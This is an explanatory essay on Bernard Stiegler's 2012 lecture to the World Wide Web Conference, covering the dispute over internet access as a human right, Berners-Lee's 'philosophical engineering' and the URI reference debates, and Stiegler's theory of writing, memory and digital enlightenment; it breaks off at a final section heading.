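# Bernard Stiegler's "Die Aufklärung in the Age of Philosophical Engineering" and the Web

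## What was the lecture, and which dispute did it enter?

*Die Aufklärung in the Age of Philosophical Engineering* is a lecture that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) gave on 20 April 2012 at the World Wide Web Conference in Lyon, a yearly meeting of the researchers and engineers who build the web. *Aufklärung* is German for the Enlightenment. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, called web design "philosophical engineering" because its specifications settle questions that philosophers usually only analyse. Stiegler argued that twenty years of public access to the web had not made society enlightened. He supported a universal right to internet access, which Berners-Lee and others were then demanding, but thought its defenders had not yet said what sort of access they meant.

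Stiegler directed the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. He had also co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association for an industrial politics of what it calls technologies of the mind. Barker (2012), in *Enchantment, disenchantment, re-enchantment*, dates Stiegler's turn towards openly political writing from its creation in 2005. He also had practical experience of computing. In *Interview of Bernard Stiegler*, published by the conference's organising committee, IW3C2, he described a working group on digital reading that he and Alain Giffard set up in 1989 inside the body that became the new French national library. They wanted to link communities of annotators through "Computer Aided Reading Stations". The project used an older markup language, SGML, because web standards did not yet exist, and political changes later ended it.

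The Ars Industrialis site carries a French text of the lecture, *L'esprit des Lumières à l'époque du philosophical engineering*, and Daniel Ross's English translation. A French sentence that calls automation the shadow of digital light has no counterpart in the English. Intellectica, a French journal of cognitive science, printed a French version in its issue 59 and also lists it under an English title, as Stiegler (2013), *Die Aufklärung. In the Age of Philosophical Engineering*. The online journal Computational Culture probably printed the lecture too. A notice by dusan (2012), *Computational Culture, a Journal of Software Studies, Issue Two (2012)*, lists Stiegler among the contributors to the September 2012 issue but gives no titles.

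### The internet, the web and Kant's idea of maturity

The dispute depends on the difference between the internet and the web, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The internet is the network of networks that moves data between computers under shared rules, or protocols, the basic ones being TCP and IP. The web is one of the systems that run on it. In Berners-Lee (2010), *Long Live the Web*, the web's inventor reduced it to three operations: an author writes a page in the HTML format, names it with a URI (the string that identifies a thing on the web, such as a web address) and serves it over the internet using HTTP. No central authority has to approve the page.

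This works because browsers, servers and authors all follow the same published technical specifications, called web standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Berners-Lee directed in 2012, writes many of them. A right to internet access would be a right to the network that the web runs on. Stiegler spoke mostly about the web, and he moved between the web and the internet with little explanation.

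Stiegler opened with a question about maturity. In a 1784 essay, Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as the exit from *Unmündigkeit*, the German word for being legally under age. Kant used it to mean the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He called this condition self-incurred because people remain in it out of laziness and a lack of courage rather than a lack of intelligence. His remedy was to think for oneself and to argue before what he called the reading public.

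Stiegler asked whether digital society had become *mündig*, or mature, in Kant's sense, and answered "Certainly not". As evidence he listed proliferating troubles, from mental disorders to military problems, most of which have little to do with Kant's definition. The exception is that companies record what people do online and use the traces to profile their behaviour. He said this increases people's heteronomy, meaning that they are governed by rules from outside themselves. Kant blamed the immature for their own condition. Stiegler, without remarking on the difference, looked for the cause in techniques and institutions, so he asked for a new legal framework as well as courage.

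A passage in Kant's essay would have supported Stiegler's argument, though Stiegler did not cite it. Kant's list of the guardians who spare people the effort of thinking begins with a book that replaces the reader's own understanding, so a society can have plenty of books and remain immature in Kant's sense.

### The quarrel over access

Vinton Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP and by then a vice president of Google, began the exchange on 4 January 2012 with a New York Times opinion piece, *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right*. He was responding to the Arab uprisings of the previous year, when protesters had organised online and several governments had tried to cut them off. Also in 2011, a United Nations special rapporteur, Frank La Rue, had called the internet an indispensable tool for realising human rights. Cerf accepted that the protests could not have happened as they did without the internet,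 but he denied that this made access to it a right, because "technology is an enabler of rights, not a right itself".

Cerf argues that human rights are the things people need for healthy and meaningful lives, such as freedom from torture, and that they are best stated as outcomes. The tools that serve those outcomes are eventually replaced by others. It was once hard to make a living without a horse, but the right that mattered was the right to make a living. If we count a tool as a human right, Cerf says, "we will end up valuing the wrong things".

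He conceded that there was a stronger case for access as a civil right, which the law confers, than as a right people hold simply as human beings. He compared it to the American policy of "universal service", under which telephone lines must reach even remote regions. He then turned to an issue he considered more fundamental, the duty of engineers to support people's rights and protect users from harms such as viruses that silently invade their machines.

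Berners-Lee had taken the other side before Cerf wrote. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he called access to the web a human right and compared it with water, according to *Berners-Lee*, a post by jbrodkin on the technology site Slashdot. He granted that people can live without the web but not without water, but argued that among people who have water, the gap between those with web access and those without keeps widening.

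Berners-Lee then wrote the opening paper of the Digital Enlightenment Forum's *Digital Enlightenment Yearbook 2012* (2012) with Harry Halpin, a computer scientist and philosopher of the web. Stiegler's French text gives the paper's title as *Internet Access is a Human Right* and describes it as a dialogue with Cerf. Berners-Lee and Halpin argued that governments and companies have a growing motive to control the internet, and that people need protection because access brings capabilities that become "constitutive of human thought and social life". A farmer who replaces his horse with a tractor still has the same goal, to make a living. But if access is constitutive, it becomes part of how people think and live together, so it is not separate from the goal as the horse is.

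Stiegler gave the lecture as a sympathetic associate of Halpin. In *The Philosophical and Technical Legacy of Bernard Stiegler* (2021), Halpin names Stiegler as his postdoctoral adviser. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* records that an EU-funded project of Halpin's on the philosophy of the web held one of its workshops at the Lyon conference.

The conference ran from 16 to 20 April. LIRIS, a Lyon computing laboratory that helped to organise it, puts attendance at 1,800 people of 54 nationalities in its account, *www2012*, while Global Voices' *Tim Berners-Lee* puts it at around 2,500. On 19 April the organisers put Cerf's question to a plenary panel of Berners-Lee; Neelie Kroes, the European Commissioner for the Digital Agenda; and Gilles Babinet, who chaired France's National Digital Council. The programme note, IW3C2's *Web as a human right?*, quotes Cerf's sentence about enablers. It also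 cites a 2010 poll for the BBC World Service of more than 27,000 adults in 26 countries, almost four in five of whom considered the internet a fundamental right. The first question for discussion was whether the internet is "only a tool or more than that". Stiegler spoke at nine the next morning, according to the timetable in IW3C2's *Plenary sessions webcast*.

Stiegler began by thanking three allies, Berners-Lee, Halpin and Kroes, and said that Kroes had called for a new Enlightenment philosophy for the digital age. Kroes had addressed the conference just before the panel, but in that speech, Kroes (2012), *What does it mean to be open online?*, she talked about open standards, public data, copyright and net neutrality, and did not use the word "Enlightenment". Stiegler gave no reference for his remark, and its source remains unidentified. It may have come from the Digital Enlightenment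 Forum, though the link is only circumstantial. In the foreword to the yearbook, George Metakides traces the Forum to a report on trust in the information society that contributed to the Digital Agenda for Europe, the policy Kroes was responsible for.

### Writing as a counterexample

Stiegler reported Cerf as holding that internet access "cannot be subjected to law" because digital technology is an artefact that never stops changing. Cerf had not written that. He allowed that law and policy could secure access, and he cited universal service as an example. The discrepancy comes partly from translation. In the French version, Cerf denies that access can be "un objet de droit", and *droit* means both law and a right. But the French version also presents change as Cerf's whole reason, whereas Cerf used it only to bring out a more basic point, that tools are means to ends that outlast them.

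Stiegler used the alphabet to counter the position he ascribed to Cerf. Writing, he argued, was also an artefact, and law and geometry originated with it in Greece. It later became so stable and widespread that it seemed to reveal the universal structures of language and thought. Because writing has been stable for so long, people may forget that it is a technology. So being artificial and changeable does not disqualify a technology from grounding law.

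This succeeds as a reply to the claim about change but falls short as a reply to what Cerf wrote, because something can be the foundation of law without anyone having a right to it. Athenians cut their laws in stone even though many Athenians could not read. Cerf could accept the whole history and still answer that the city owed its citizens laws they could find out about, whether from an inscription or a herald.

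Stiegler briefly gave a second argument. He said Berners-Lee and Halpin can raise the question of a right "precisely because" the web belongs to a technical system that could be different and could even disappear. People need a guarantee only for things they could lose, so the web's changeability is a reason to protect it. This argument is better, but it still does not explain why the guarantee should cover the tool rather than the outcome.

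We can reconstruct an answer from his next question, about the part writing played in forming thought itself. If literate people can think certain thoughts only because they write, nobody can specify the outcome first and then look for a tool to achieve it. The same would have to be true of the web. Stiegler did not show this in his reply to Cerf, but left it to his account of memory and technique in the rest of the lecture.

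Philosophers of human rights have answered Cerf with a simpler argument that needs no theory of writing. Mathiesen (2012), in *The Human Right to Internet Access*, grants that internet access is not a primary right but denies that this settles the question, because many rights are derived from other rights. Some are specific forms of a general right and others protect one, and they can change with circumstances. Her example is freedom of the press, which originally meant that people may use the printing press without interference from the state. This right to use a particular machine arose when the machine spread. A government that banned newspapers could not credibly claim to respect free speech on the grounds that print is only one means to it.

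The example is strong, but it supports only half of what campaigners want. Freedom of the press stops the state from smashing presses but does not oblige it to provide them. Mathiesen recognizes this and adds an argument for provision. She holds that communication is a "linchpin" right because people need it to exercise and defend their other rights, and that in many countries they can increasingly find information or reach others only online. She concludes that states must ensure people can get connected. Her argument for provision therefore depends on how far other channels have closed, which varies from country to country.

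Reglitz (2020), in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access*, comes closest to Stiegler's own analogy. He argues that internet access is justified by the other rights it serves, but is still a distinct right because no other right includes it and nothing else serves the same purpose. He points out that the right to literacy has the same structure. Literacy is skill in using an artefact, so Cerf's test would seem to exclude it, yet few people would deny that it is a human right just because scripts change. Stiegler could have answered Cerf directly if he had compared internet access with learning to read instead of with the origin of law.

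It also shows that a defender has to prove the thing has no adequate substitute. The horse fails this test if people could make a living without one. Reglitz's evidence for the internet is mixed. He cites the campaign against the TTIP trade treaty between the EU and the United States, whose organisers collected over three million signatures online, but he admits that the protest could have been possible offline at much greater cost, so the example shows only that the internet made it more efficient. His better argument is about exclusion. Where the internet is scarce, letters and meetings can serve everyone fairly, but once most people conduct politics online, those without access are like people in a crowd where others have megaphones. On this view, the right arises as the technology spreads. Cerf could accept much of this, because it ties the right to circumstances and lets it lapse when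 they change.

The remaining disagreement is partly about whether the law should recognise a new right or apply existing ones. De Hert and Kloza (2012), in *Internet (access) as a new fundamental right*, weigh the arguments on both sides and examine how existing rights, especially freedom of expression, already protect both online content and the connection itself. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the exchange of ideas "through any media". Amnesty International USA quoted those words against Cerf, but a sceptic could also quote them to argue that no new right is needed.

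International law has not gone much further. Reglitz notes that the UN General Assembly's 2016 resolution is non-binding and mainly concerns the protection of offline rights online. In *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?*, Tomalty says that headlines announcing the UN had made internet access a human right were misleading. Some governments have acted on their own. Finland and Estonia recognised a right for their citizens before the Lyon panel met, and the Indian state of Kerala has declared one since. In October 2020, Berners-Lee was still asking European leaders for recognition, in a speech reproduced in the Web Foundation's *It's time to recognise internet access as a human right* (2020). Cambridge University Press' *Free internet access as a human right* (2025) describes the idea as increasingly popular. It also cites an estimate by the British regulator Ofcom that 7 per cent of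 people over sixteen in the UK had no internet access at home in 2023, some of them by choice.

### Which access?

Stiegler agreed with Berners-Lee and Halpin that the right exists. He then asked what "access" means in their claim, what type of access would bring "light or enlightenment, rather than darkness or shadow", and under what conditions it would benefit people and their societies. He said writing had raised the same difficulty for Socrates, since it could build up the mind or ruin it.

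For Kroes, openness meant that consumers could always choose the full internet, though they might prefer something cheaper and narrower if its limits were plain to them. Mathiesen counts access as meaningful when people can reach and operate the technology and have the basic knowledge to communicate with it. Reglitz requires that access be uncensored, unmonitored and free of charge for those who cannot pay. His condition that access be unmonitored comes closest to Stiegler's worry, because nobody can profile a user without monitoring. Kroes's and Mathiesen's conditions could be met even if a company selected every page a person saw from a record of past clicks, as long as that person had a fast connection, a free choice of provider and the skill to use both. By Kant's standard that person may still be under age. Stiegler went on to claim that people in that position have, besides the right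 of access, a right and a duty to know how such automatic processes work.

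## What did Berners-Lee and Halpin mean by "philosophical engineering"?

Berners-Lee first used the phrase in public in July 2003, in an argument about names. He and his colleagues at the W3C were designing the semantic web, a project to publish data in formal languages so that machines can combine it and draw inferences. Its basic language, RDF, expresses information as three-part statements (subject, property and object) and uses URIs to name the parts. If two strangers publish statements using the same URI, a program can merge them as facts about one thing. A URI can name things other than web pages, and a 1998 internet standard already allowed URIs for people, companies and library books.

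Merging goes wrong if the strangers use the URI for different things. On 30 June 2003, Berners-Lee therefore asked the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), the committee responsible for the web's overall design, to state some principles. These were that each URI has a single meaning, that its owner has authority over that meaning, and that other people cannot change it by persistently misusing the URI.

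Pat Hayes, a logician who was then writing the formal semantics of RDF, called these requirements impossible in a 16 July message to the group's public mailing list, www-tag (Hayes 2003). He argued from model theory, the mathematical study of how sentences relate to what they describe. An interpretation assigns things to names. A set of statements rules out the interpretations that would make it false, but usually leaves many others. Adding statements rules out more interpretations, but does not leave only one. Logicians have known since Gödel that even the axioms of arithmetic fit unintended structures. Hayes argued that if people cannot fix the meaning of 2 + 2 = 4, the W3C cannot fix what a URI refers to by announcing that it refers to one thing.

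Berners-Lee (2003) replied within hours that "we are not analyzing a world, we are building it". He called himself and his colleagues "philosophical engineers", who declare a protocol and persuade people to keep to it by showing that it has useful properties. His example was the "From:" field of an email, which the specification defined as the sender's mailbox. Spammers filled it with whatever would get past the filters and said it meant whatever they wanted. The courts sided with the specification and jailed spammers for identity theft.

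Hayes liked the example but noted that the courts, not the specification, had decided the matter. He said he had used a URI ambiguously the month before, and asked what Berners-Lee was going to sue him for. The two cases differ because other people can check whether a sender's address is false, but they may never notice that someone means something slightly different by a URI.

Berners-Lee gave his best answer the next day. He wrote that people need to settle an ambiguity only when it would lead to inconsistency, and that they can then ask the URI's owner which interpretation is right and drop the other. He described how a working group had dealt with the URI for "transitive property", meaning a relation like "is an ancestor of", where an ancestor of your ancestor is also your ancestor. The members argued over drafts, consulted textbooks, and wrote separate programs, which then worked together.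 He granted that nobody could prove the programmers had the same thing in mind. The example shows that people can agree on a definition well enough to build on it, which is less than he had asked the TAG to declare.

### A web that works like mathematics

In the same message, Berners-Lee wrote that he was defining the semantic web "NOT to work like natural language" but like mathematics. In conversation, people use context to work out who "Fido" is, and they can ask if two dogs come into the room, but logic has no equivalent. If x = 1 in one document and x = 0 in another, a reader can avoid the contradiction by supposing that x stands for different things, but then nobody can infer anything from the two together. He also expected most of the traffic to concern data such as dates, dollar totals and bank identifiers, which raise few philosophical problems.

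St.Laurent (2003), a writer on web technology, quoted both remarks in an objection he sent to the list on 18 July. He argued that engineers whose systems deal with people have to allow for the uncertainty people bring, and that Berners-Lee seemed instead to want people out of the way of his mathematics. He said the existing web handled human factors very well and asked the TAG to carry that success over.

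Berners-Lee and St.Laurent had argued about this the day before on another public W3C list. Older hypertext systems needed complete consistency, whereas on the web a link can break and everything else still works. Berners-Lee said the semantic web would be just as tolerant of errors. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a single assertion that 1 = 2 would ruin a logical system. Programs would therefore work with a limited set of documents, and people would fix the errors they found there. St.Laurent replied that designers should start by assuming the system is broken, instead of adding repairs once it is finished.

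Berners-Lee did give people the job of agreeing on meanings and repairing mistakes, so St.Laurent was not quite fair. But he gave most of that job to working groups and the owners of URIs. He imagined a thousand experts poring over a formal classification of marsupials, after which millions of schoolchildren would happily use its URI because "the arguments will have been done". He presented this as an advantage, which it is for exchanging data. But children who adopt a definition without learning the arguments behind it resemble Kant's immature reader, who relies on a book instead of his own understanding.

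Hayes and Berners-Lee partly settled their dispute. On 22 July Hayes separated two questions. The first was technical. Programs that merge RDF data treat every occurrence of a URI as the same name, so people who share a URI have already agreed to mean the same thing by it, and the W3C did not need to add that it refers to exactly one thing. Berners-Lee accepted "mean" in place of "denote" and was relieved that his view now seemed obvious rather than crazy. The second question was whether people all over the world could keep their concepts aligned. Hayes doubted it, and compared the hope to Leibniz's dream of a universal logical language. But he agreed that global names were a reasonable place to start, as long as everyone understood that something more sophisticated would eventually have to replace them. He also suggested that the W3C advise people on choosing meanings for their URIs, instead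 of presenting unique reference as a natural law.

In a message to another W3C mailing list that September, Berners-Lee explained that a specification is prescriptive, whereas the usual theories of language describe how people already speak. This is the clearest statement of what he meant by philosophical engineering. It is also a partial answer to Hayes, since designers can decide what counts as a mistake in their system even if they cannot stop people from making it.

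### Does a URI name the Eiffel Tower or a page about it?

Suppose a web address (URI) ending in "EiffelTower" opens a page about the tower. One database uses this URI to refer to the tower and gives its completion date as 1889. Another uses it to refer to the page and gives a date in 2003. A program that merges the databases treats the tower and the page as one object with two dates, and perhaps with both an engineer and a web designer as its makers.

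Berners-Lee (2002), in *What do HTTP URIs Identify?*, argued that an HTTP URI names the document at that address. Suppose he sends a friend the address of a page with a picture of a car and writes that the car is a Toyota, but the friend finds a table of the car's weight and registration number. Both have seen information about the same car, but the link has failed because people expect it to lead to the same information, not merely the same subject. He also wanted to be able to recommend a page about the Vietnam War without recommending the war. He was in a minority on the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), and some of his opponents thought the owner of a URI should be free to use it to name the page, the car or anything else.

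The TAG filed the dispute as issue httpRange-14. "Range" is the mathematical term for the set of a function's possible results, and the question was what sort of thing an HTTP address can lead to. Fielding (2005), a co-author of the HTTP standard, announced a compromise on www-tag in June 2005. It relies on the three-digit status code that a server sends back when a browser requests an address:

- A code beginning with 2 means success. The URI then names an "information resource", which the W3C defined as something whose essential characteristics can be conveyed in a message.
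- The code 303 means "See Other" and sends the browser to a different address. The original URI could then name anything.
- A code beginning with 4 reports an error, and the nature of the thing remains unknown.

Under this rule, the server must answer a request for the tower's URI with 303 and the address of the page, instead of sending the page itself. The browser then requests that address and receives the page, without the user noticing the redirect. Because the tower and the page now have separate URIs, the 1889 date can go with the tower and the 2003 date with the page. Berners-Lee wrote in 2006 that the compromise worked quite well.

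Hayes and Halpin, in *In Defense of Ambiguity* (2008), thought it rested on a confusion between access and reference. A URI gives access to a page through a chain of physical causes in a network, and the web's designers can determine where that chain leads. People refer to something when they use a name to talk about it, and most of the things they talk about are not on the web. The owner of the tower's URI can only describe what it refers to, and descriptions leave room for doubt, for example about whether the URI also refers to the copy in Paris, Texas.

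They also found a gap in the rule. Servers already used 303 to redirect browsers from one ordinary page to another, so the code doesn't indicate what the first URI names. They saw no reason why a URI that opens a page could not also refer to something else, and they observed that people rarely confuse Berners-Lee with his website.

This last argument is weaker for machines. Hayes and Halpin discuss a case in which a database contains a declaration that nothing can be both a person and a web page. Someone then uses the address of a W3C employee's home page to state that he lives in Kansas, and the reasoning program finds a contradiction. They admit that humans can sort this out and machines cannot, but blame the declaration that people and pages never overlap. Such declarations are useful, though, because they let a program detect errors. The 2005 rule therefore worked well for a narrow purpose.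 It let publishers keep a thing and its description apart, but what they wrote about the thing still had to identify it. The TAG called the rule "advice to the community", the form Hayes had asked for in 2003.

Not all developers had accepted this view by the time of Stiegler's lecture. Three weeks earlier, Tennison (2012) set out a rival view in *content and descriptions of web resources*, in which a server may answer a request for a teapot or a person directly with a description.

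### From Berners-Lee's phrase to Halpin's philosophy

Berners-Lee explained the phrase more fully in a November 2010 interview in Lyon, published as *Interview with Tim Berners-Lee* (Halpin and Monnin 2014). He studied physics at Oxford, where the subject was formally called "experimental philosophy". He said that protocol designers do something different, because they get to "play God" and define what words mean. People who use the system must to some extent set aside their previous philosophy. Names in the system have owners, and whoever holds the domain name in a URI has the right to define that URI and, on the semantic web, also a duty to do so. He wanted philosophers to write short, clear documents that a working group could consult when someone raised Wittgenstein, so the engineers could keep working.

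Berners-Lee did not think that designers control everything that follows from their designs. In *Web Principles, Hopes and Fears*, a lecture at Tufts University, Berners-Lee (2006) had already linked philosophical engineering to the connection between microscopic rules and macroscopic behaviour, and he counted social rules as well as technical ones. In 2010 he used email to illustrate this. Its designers wrote rules for passing messages between machines and assumed that people would send only what others wanted to read. That assumption failed at a large scale, and nobody has managed to redesign email to eliminate spam. In 2003, he had used spam as an example of a specification winning in court. By 2010 he was also using it to show that engineers have to study the effects of what they build, and Stiegler would ask something similar of them.

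Halpin adopted the phrase but not all of this. He and Hayes had defended ambiguity, so he did not believe that the owner of a name could settle what it refers to. In *Philosophical engineering*, Halpin (2014) uses the term for the creation and evolution of external representations in a universal information space. An external representation, such as a map or a web page, stands for something and exists outside anyone's head.

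Halpin started from the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They imagined a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that if the notebook functions as his memory, it is part of his mind. Philosophers still dispute this. Halpin took the argument further by applying it to web pages, which many people can read and alter, unlike one man's notebook. On his account, the web undermines the assumption that intelligence belongs to individuals.

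He used the same idea to defend the semantic web against philosophers who regarded it as classical artificial intelligence under a new name. Classical AI tried to produce intelligence by storing knowledge in a machine as symbols and having a program reason over them. The semantic web also combines symbols with logic, but Halpin argued that its representations are public and people can share them, so no single machine has to contain the intelligence. His project also compared the web's "open world" assumption with the "closed world" of traditional computer science. A closed-world program treats a statement as false if its database does not contain it. A program cannot assume this on the web, because somebody may publish the missing statement later.

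This is convincing for the web of pages, comments and tags, but less so for the system of unambiguous concepts that Berners-Lee hoped for in 2003. Hayes, himself an AI researcher, had recognised that system as an old ambition. Halpin can say that the semantic web is not a return to classical AI largely because he had stopped requiring reference to be unambiguous.

The comparison with the notebook also raises a problem of trust, because the notebook's owner wrote its entries, while strangers write web pages and a search engine selects which ones to show. Halpin discussed this in a 2015 interview, Connecticut Public's *Considering 'The Philosophy Of The Web'*, where he asked whether people must understand the algorithms that bring them knowledge before they can justify their beliefs. He pointed out that even Google's engineers could no longer follow all the settings of its search engine, but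 hoped that people could come to understand such systems collectively. Stiegler had spoken in Lyon of a right and a duty to know how automatic processes work, and Halpin's answer implies that no individual could fulfil that duty alone.

### How Halpin and Stiegler came to work together

Halpin came to Stiegler's institute, IRI, on a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU grant for training researchers. The project, PHILOWEB, aimed to bring philosophers and web engineers together. According to its final summary on CORDIS, it set out to combine Clark's idea of the extended mind with Stiegler's theory of tertiary retention, his term for memory held in a technical object such as a book or a database.

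Alexandre Monnin, who headed IRI's research on the web and metadata, was Halpin's main partner. He organised the first PhiloWeb conference at the Sorbonne in 2010 and later took over the project's website. A workshop at a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI preceded the one in Lyon. Monnin and Halpin (2012) asked in *Toward a Philosophy of The Web*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy*, whether the changes the web had caused called for a philosophy of the web.

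The lecture came out of this project. Halpin wrote the paper on internet access with Berners-Lee during a research visit to MIT. CORDIS lists the paper as "Defend the Web", describes Stiegler's lecture as a response to it, and counts the exchange among the project's successes.

The journal essays became the core of a book, *Philosophical Engineering* (Halpin and Monnin 2013), which carries the date 2014. It ends with the Berners-Lee interview and an afterword by Stiegler, "Web Philosophy", which Halpin translated into English. Halpin and IRI hosted an information day at the Centre Pompidou for a European Commission programme on "collective awareness platforms", and Stiegler gave the keynote.

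The project also set up a Philosophy of the Web Community Group at the W3C, which had 48 members when the fellowship ended. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and these groups do not issue the W3C's official standards. The group's reading list, W3C's *Publications*, includes the Lyon lecture and *Lights and Shadows in the Digital Age*, a keynote Stiegler gave at Berkeley. Stiegler addressed the engineers as a philosopher and supervised a researcher who worked with Berners-Lee, but none of these records shows that he drafted a specification or took part in the arguments over URIs.

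## How does Stiegler argue for a new Enlightenment?

Stiegler started from Kant's idea of a reading public. Kant thought that a clergyman who had to teach his church's creed should be free to criticise it in print, before that public. The public existed because printers could send the same text to thousands of strangers, who could reread it, find a mistake and publish a reply. Stiegler concluded that writing, and printed writing in particular, was a condition of enlightenment. He regarded digital technology as a form of writing, so he saw the web as a new system of publication and therefore as a new *res publica* (Latin for "public thing", the origin of "republic").

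Printing made the Enlightenment possible but did not guarantee it, since presses also printed slander. Stiegler held that light always comes with shadow, and he cited Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who argued in 1944 that the effort to make the world rational had turned into the opposite of reason. He criticized the philosophers of the first Enlightenment for depending on writing without asking what it did to thought, so a new Enlightenment would have to study its own tools.

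### From letters to clicks

Stiegler calls what writing does "grammatisation", a term he took from Sylvain Auroux, a French historian of linguistics. An alphabet turns a speaker's continuous stream of sound into a string of letters from a short list, which anyone who knows the list can copy. Auroux studied how such techniques, from ideograms to the printing press and language software, changed how people understood and used language.

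Stiegler widened the term to cover any behaviour that a technique can break into separate units and reproduce. A fitness tracker breaks a walk into steps, and a video site breaks an evening's viewing into plays, pauses and skips. Defined this way, grammatisation began some thirty thousand years ago, in the age of cave painting, and digital technology is its most recent stage. (The English version also calls the digital the "last stage of writing", but the French *dernier* can mean "latest" as well.)

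Stiegler argued that all these techniques turn time into space. Speech disappears as it is spoken, but a reader can see the beginning and end of a page together and may notice a contradiction that a listener missed. He added that speech in this form can be manipulated in two senses, because readers can work on the text and whoever controls it can use it to influence them.

But the wider definition obscures a difference between alphabetic writing and online traces. Writers and readers both use the alphabet, so Kant's public could read what its members wrote. A viewer who skips a video may not know that a company has recorded the skip. Stiegler's later demand for a right to know about hidden processes depends on the fact that most people cannot read the traces they leave online.

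### A lecture heard, remembered and transcribed

Stiegler then turned to memory, using terms from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies experience as people live it. A student listening to the lecture in Lyon would have had to keep the beginning of a sentence in mind to understand its end. Husserl called this primary retention, which is part of hearing and not yet a memory. If she recalled a remark about Socrates that evening, that would be secondary retention. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which in this example is the transcript of the lecture, which people who were never in Lyon can use.

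Stiegler applied the term to more than writing. As Crogan explains in *Bernard Stiegler*, an introduction to his philosophy, even a hammer or a knapped flint preserves the gestures that produced it. Writing and databases belong to a narrower group of techniques that people developed specifically to support memory.

In Lyon, Stiegler said little about how the three kinds of retention affect one another. His translator Daniel Ross explains this in a memorial lecture, Ross (2023), *Too Soon / Too Late*. Someone who plays the same record twice experiences it differently each time, although the sound is identical. Listeners select what they notice based on what they remember, which by the second playing includes the first. If the student reads the transcript and then watches a recording of the lecture, she will notice points she missed in the hall, because the transcript has changed her memories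 and they in turn have changed what she perceives. Stiegler's case for education depends on this loop.

### Does the archive make knowledge or store it?

If records can change how people perceive, they may also be part of how people come to know things. Stiegler, crediting Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, held that people produce knowledge in material archives rather than merely storing it there afterwards. Someone who divides 7,429 by 23 on paper, for example, finds the answer by writing out the working. Stiegler's own example, taken from a late essay by Husserl, was geometry. The Greeks could reason rigorously about shapes because they could record an argument step by step and check it.

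Foucault's concept of the archive gives Stiegler doubtful support, though the argument from geometry is strong enough without it. Foucault used "archive" to mean the rules that govern what people in a given period can say, and he expressly distinguished it from the documents a culture has kept. Stiegler acknowledged that Foucault had not connected the archive with grammatisation or retention.

Archives also let people shape one another. Stiegler called this transindividuation, adapting a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Suppose a woman follows her grandmother's soup recipe, finds it too salty and writes a correction in the margin. Her cousins then cook from the corrected page. She has become a better cook, and the family now means something slightly different by "our soup". Over centuries, scholars in a discipline do the same with published papers.

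Stiegler then claimed, more boldly, that philosophy had concealed the role of technique from the beginning by imagining a pure thought that exists before anyone expresses it. His example was Kant's *a priori* knowledge, which does not depend on experience for its justification. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, however, Kant grants that all knowledge begins with experience but denies that it all arises from experience. A follower of Kant can similarly grant that the Greeks needed writing to discover geometry but deny that the truth of a theorem depends on writing. Stiegler did not answer this objection in Lyon. The objection does not undermine his political conclusion, which requires only that people use techniques to acquire the ability to reason and can lose that ability.

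### How a technique short-circuits the mind

According to Stiegler, the mind forms itself by putting its contents outside itself and taking them back in. A book or a database is "dead" until it changes somebody's own memories. A technique short-circuits people when they use it without taking anything back in. Suppose two drivers move to the same town. One studies a map and no longer needs it after a month. The other follows a satnav and arrives just as reliably, but after a year still gets lost without it.

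In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that pupils with books will seem wise without having learned anything. Stiegler agreed that writing carries this danger, but he rejected doing without it because he thought a mind would not develop without putting its thoughts into an external form. He quoted Walter Ong, a historian of literacy, who argued that literate people think in ways that depend on writing even when they are speaking.

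Stiegler cited Maryanne Wolf, an American researcher on reading, as evidence that the process is physical. In *Proust and the Squid* (2007), she argued that nobody is born with a brain for reading and that people rearrange their brains by learning to read. Stiegler also reported, from her discussion of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, that new circuits can replace existing ones. He said we were now passing from the reading brain to a "digital brain" and asked, as Wolf had, what it is important to preserve.

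Stiegler thought the answer lay partly outside the brain. To learn to read, a child needs eyes and a brain, but also a book and, usually, a school. He called the joint study of bodily, technical and social organs "general organology". In practice, it implies that a new device does not determine its own effects. He argued that writing could become a new stage of thought only where social organisations, such as Plato's academy, made sure that people re-internalised it.

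Digital writing is therefore a *pharmakon*, a Greek word meaning both remedy and poison. A pocket calculator similarly helps pupils who have learned to estimate catch their own mistakes, but those who haven't will copy an answer that is ten times too big. Stiegler warned that without a new politics of knowledge, automatic systems would slowly short-circuit the digital brain.

### What the new Enlightenment would require

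Stiegler looked to education to fulfil people's right and duty to know about the automatic processes that may otherwise manipulate them unseen. In the French text he added that people should learn to think with these processes as well as operate them. Philosophers would have to study the shadows of digital technology as well as its light. He also wanted every academic discipline to adopt a common framework, "digital studies", for examining how its instruments and records form its knowledge. A historian who searches scanned newspapers, for example, finds only the words that the scanning software has recognised, and should know how that software tends to fail. Engineers' tasks would include combining the social web with the semantic web.

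These demands fit Stiegler's account of the mind, but they are in tension with Kant's distrust of guardians. Stiegler relied on schools and academies for the cure, though they can produce obedient pupils as easily as independent ones. He did not explain how to distinguish institutions that help people take knowledge back in from those that drill them. He may also have overstated the need for such institutions, given that, as Crogan relates, he began studying philosophy in prison while serving a sentence for armed robbery.

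Stiegler later tried to build an institution of the kind he had in mind. *Crediting Stiegler* (Moore, 2024) describes the Plaine Commune Contributive Learning Territory, where residents and academics were to work together on local problems. Its most visible project was a clinic focused on the effects of excessive screen time on young children. One of its more notable achievements was a babysitting network, set up because the organisers realised that exhausted parents were using screens to look after their children. This supports Stiegler's view that the harm of a device depends on the social arrangements around it. But the project fell far short of a reform of all knowledge, and Moore reports that Stiegler privately dismissed his experiments of this kind as a failure.

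### Do people read worse on screens?

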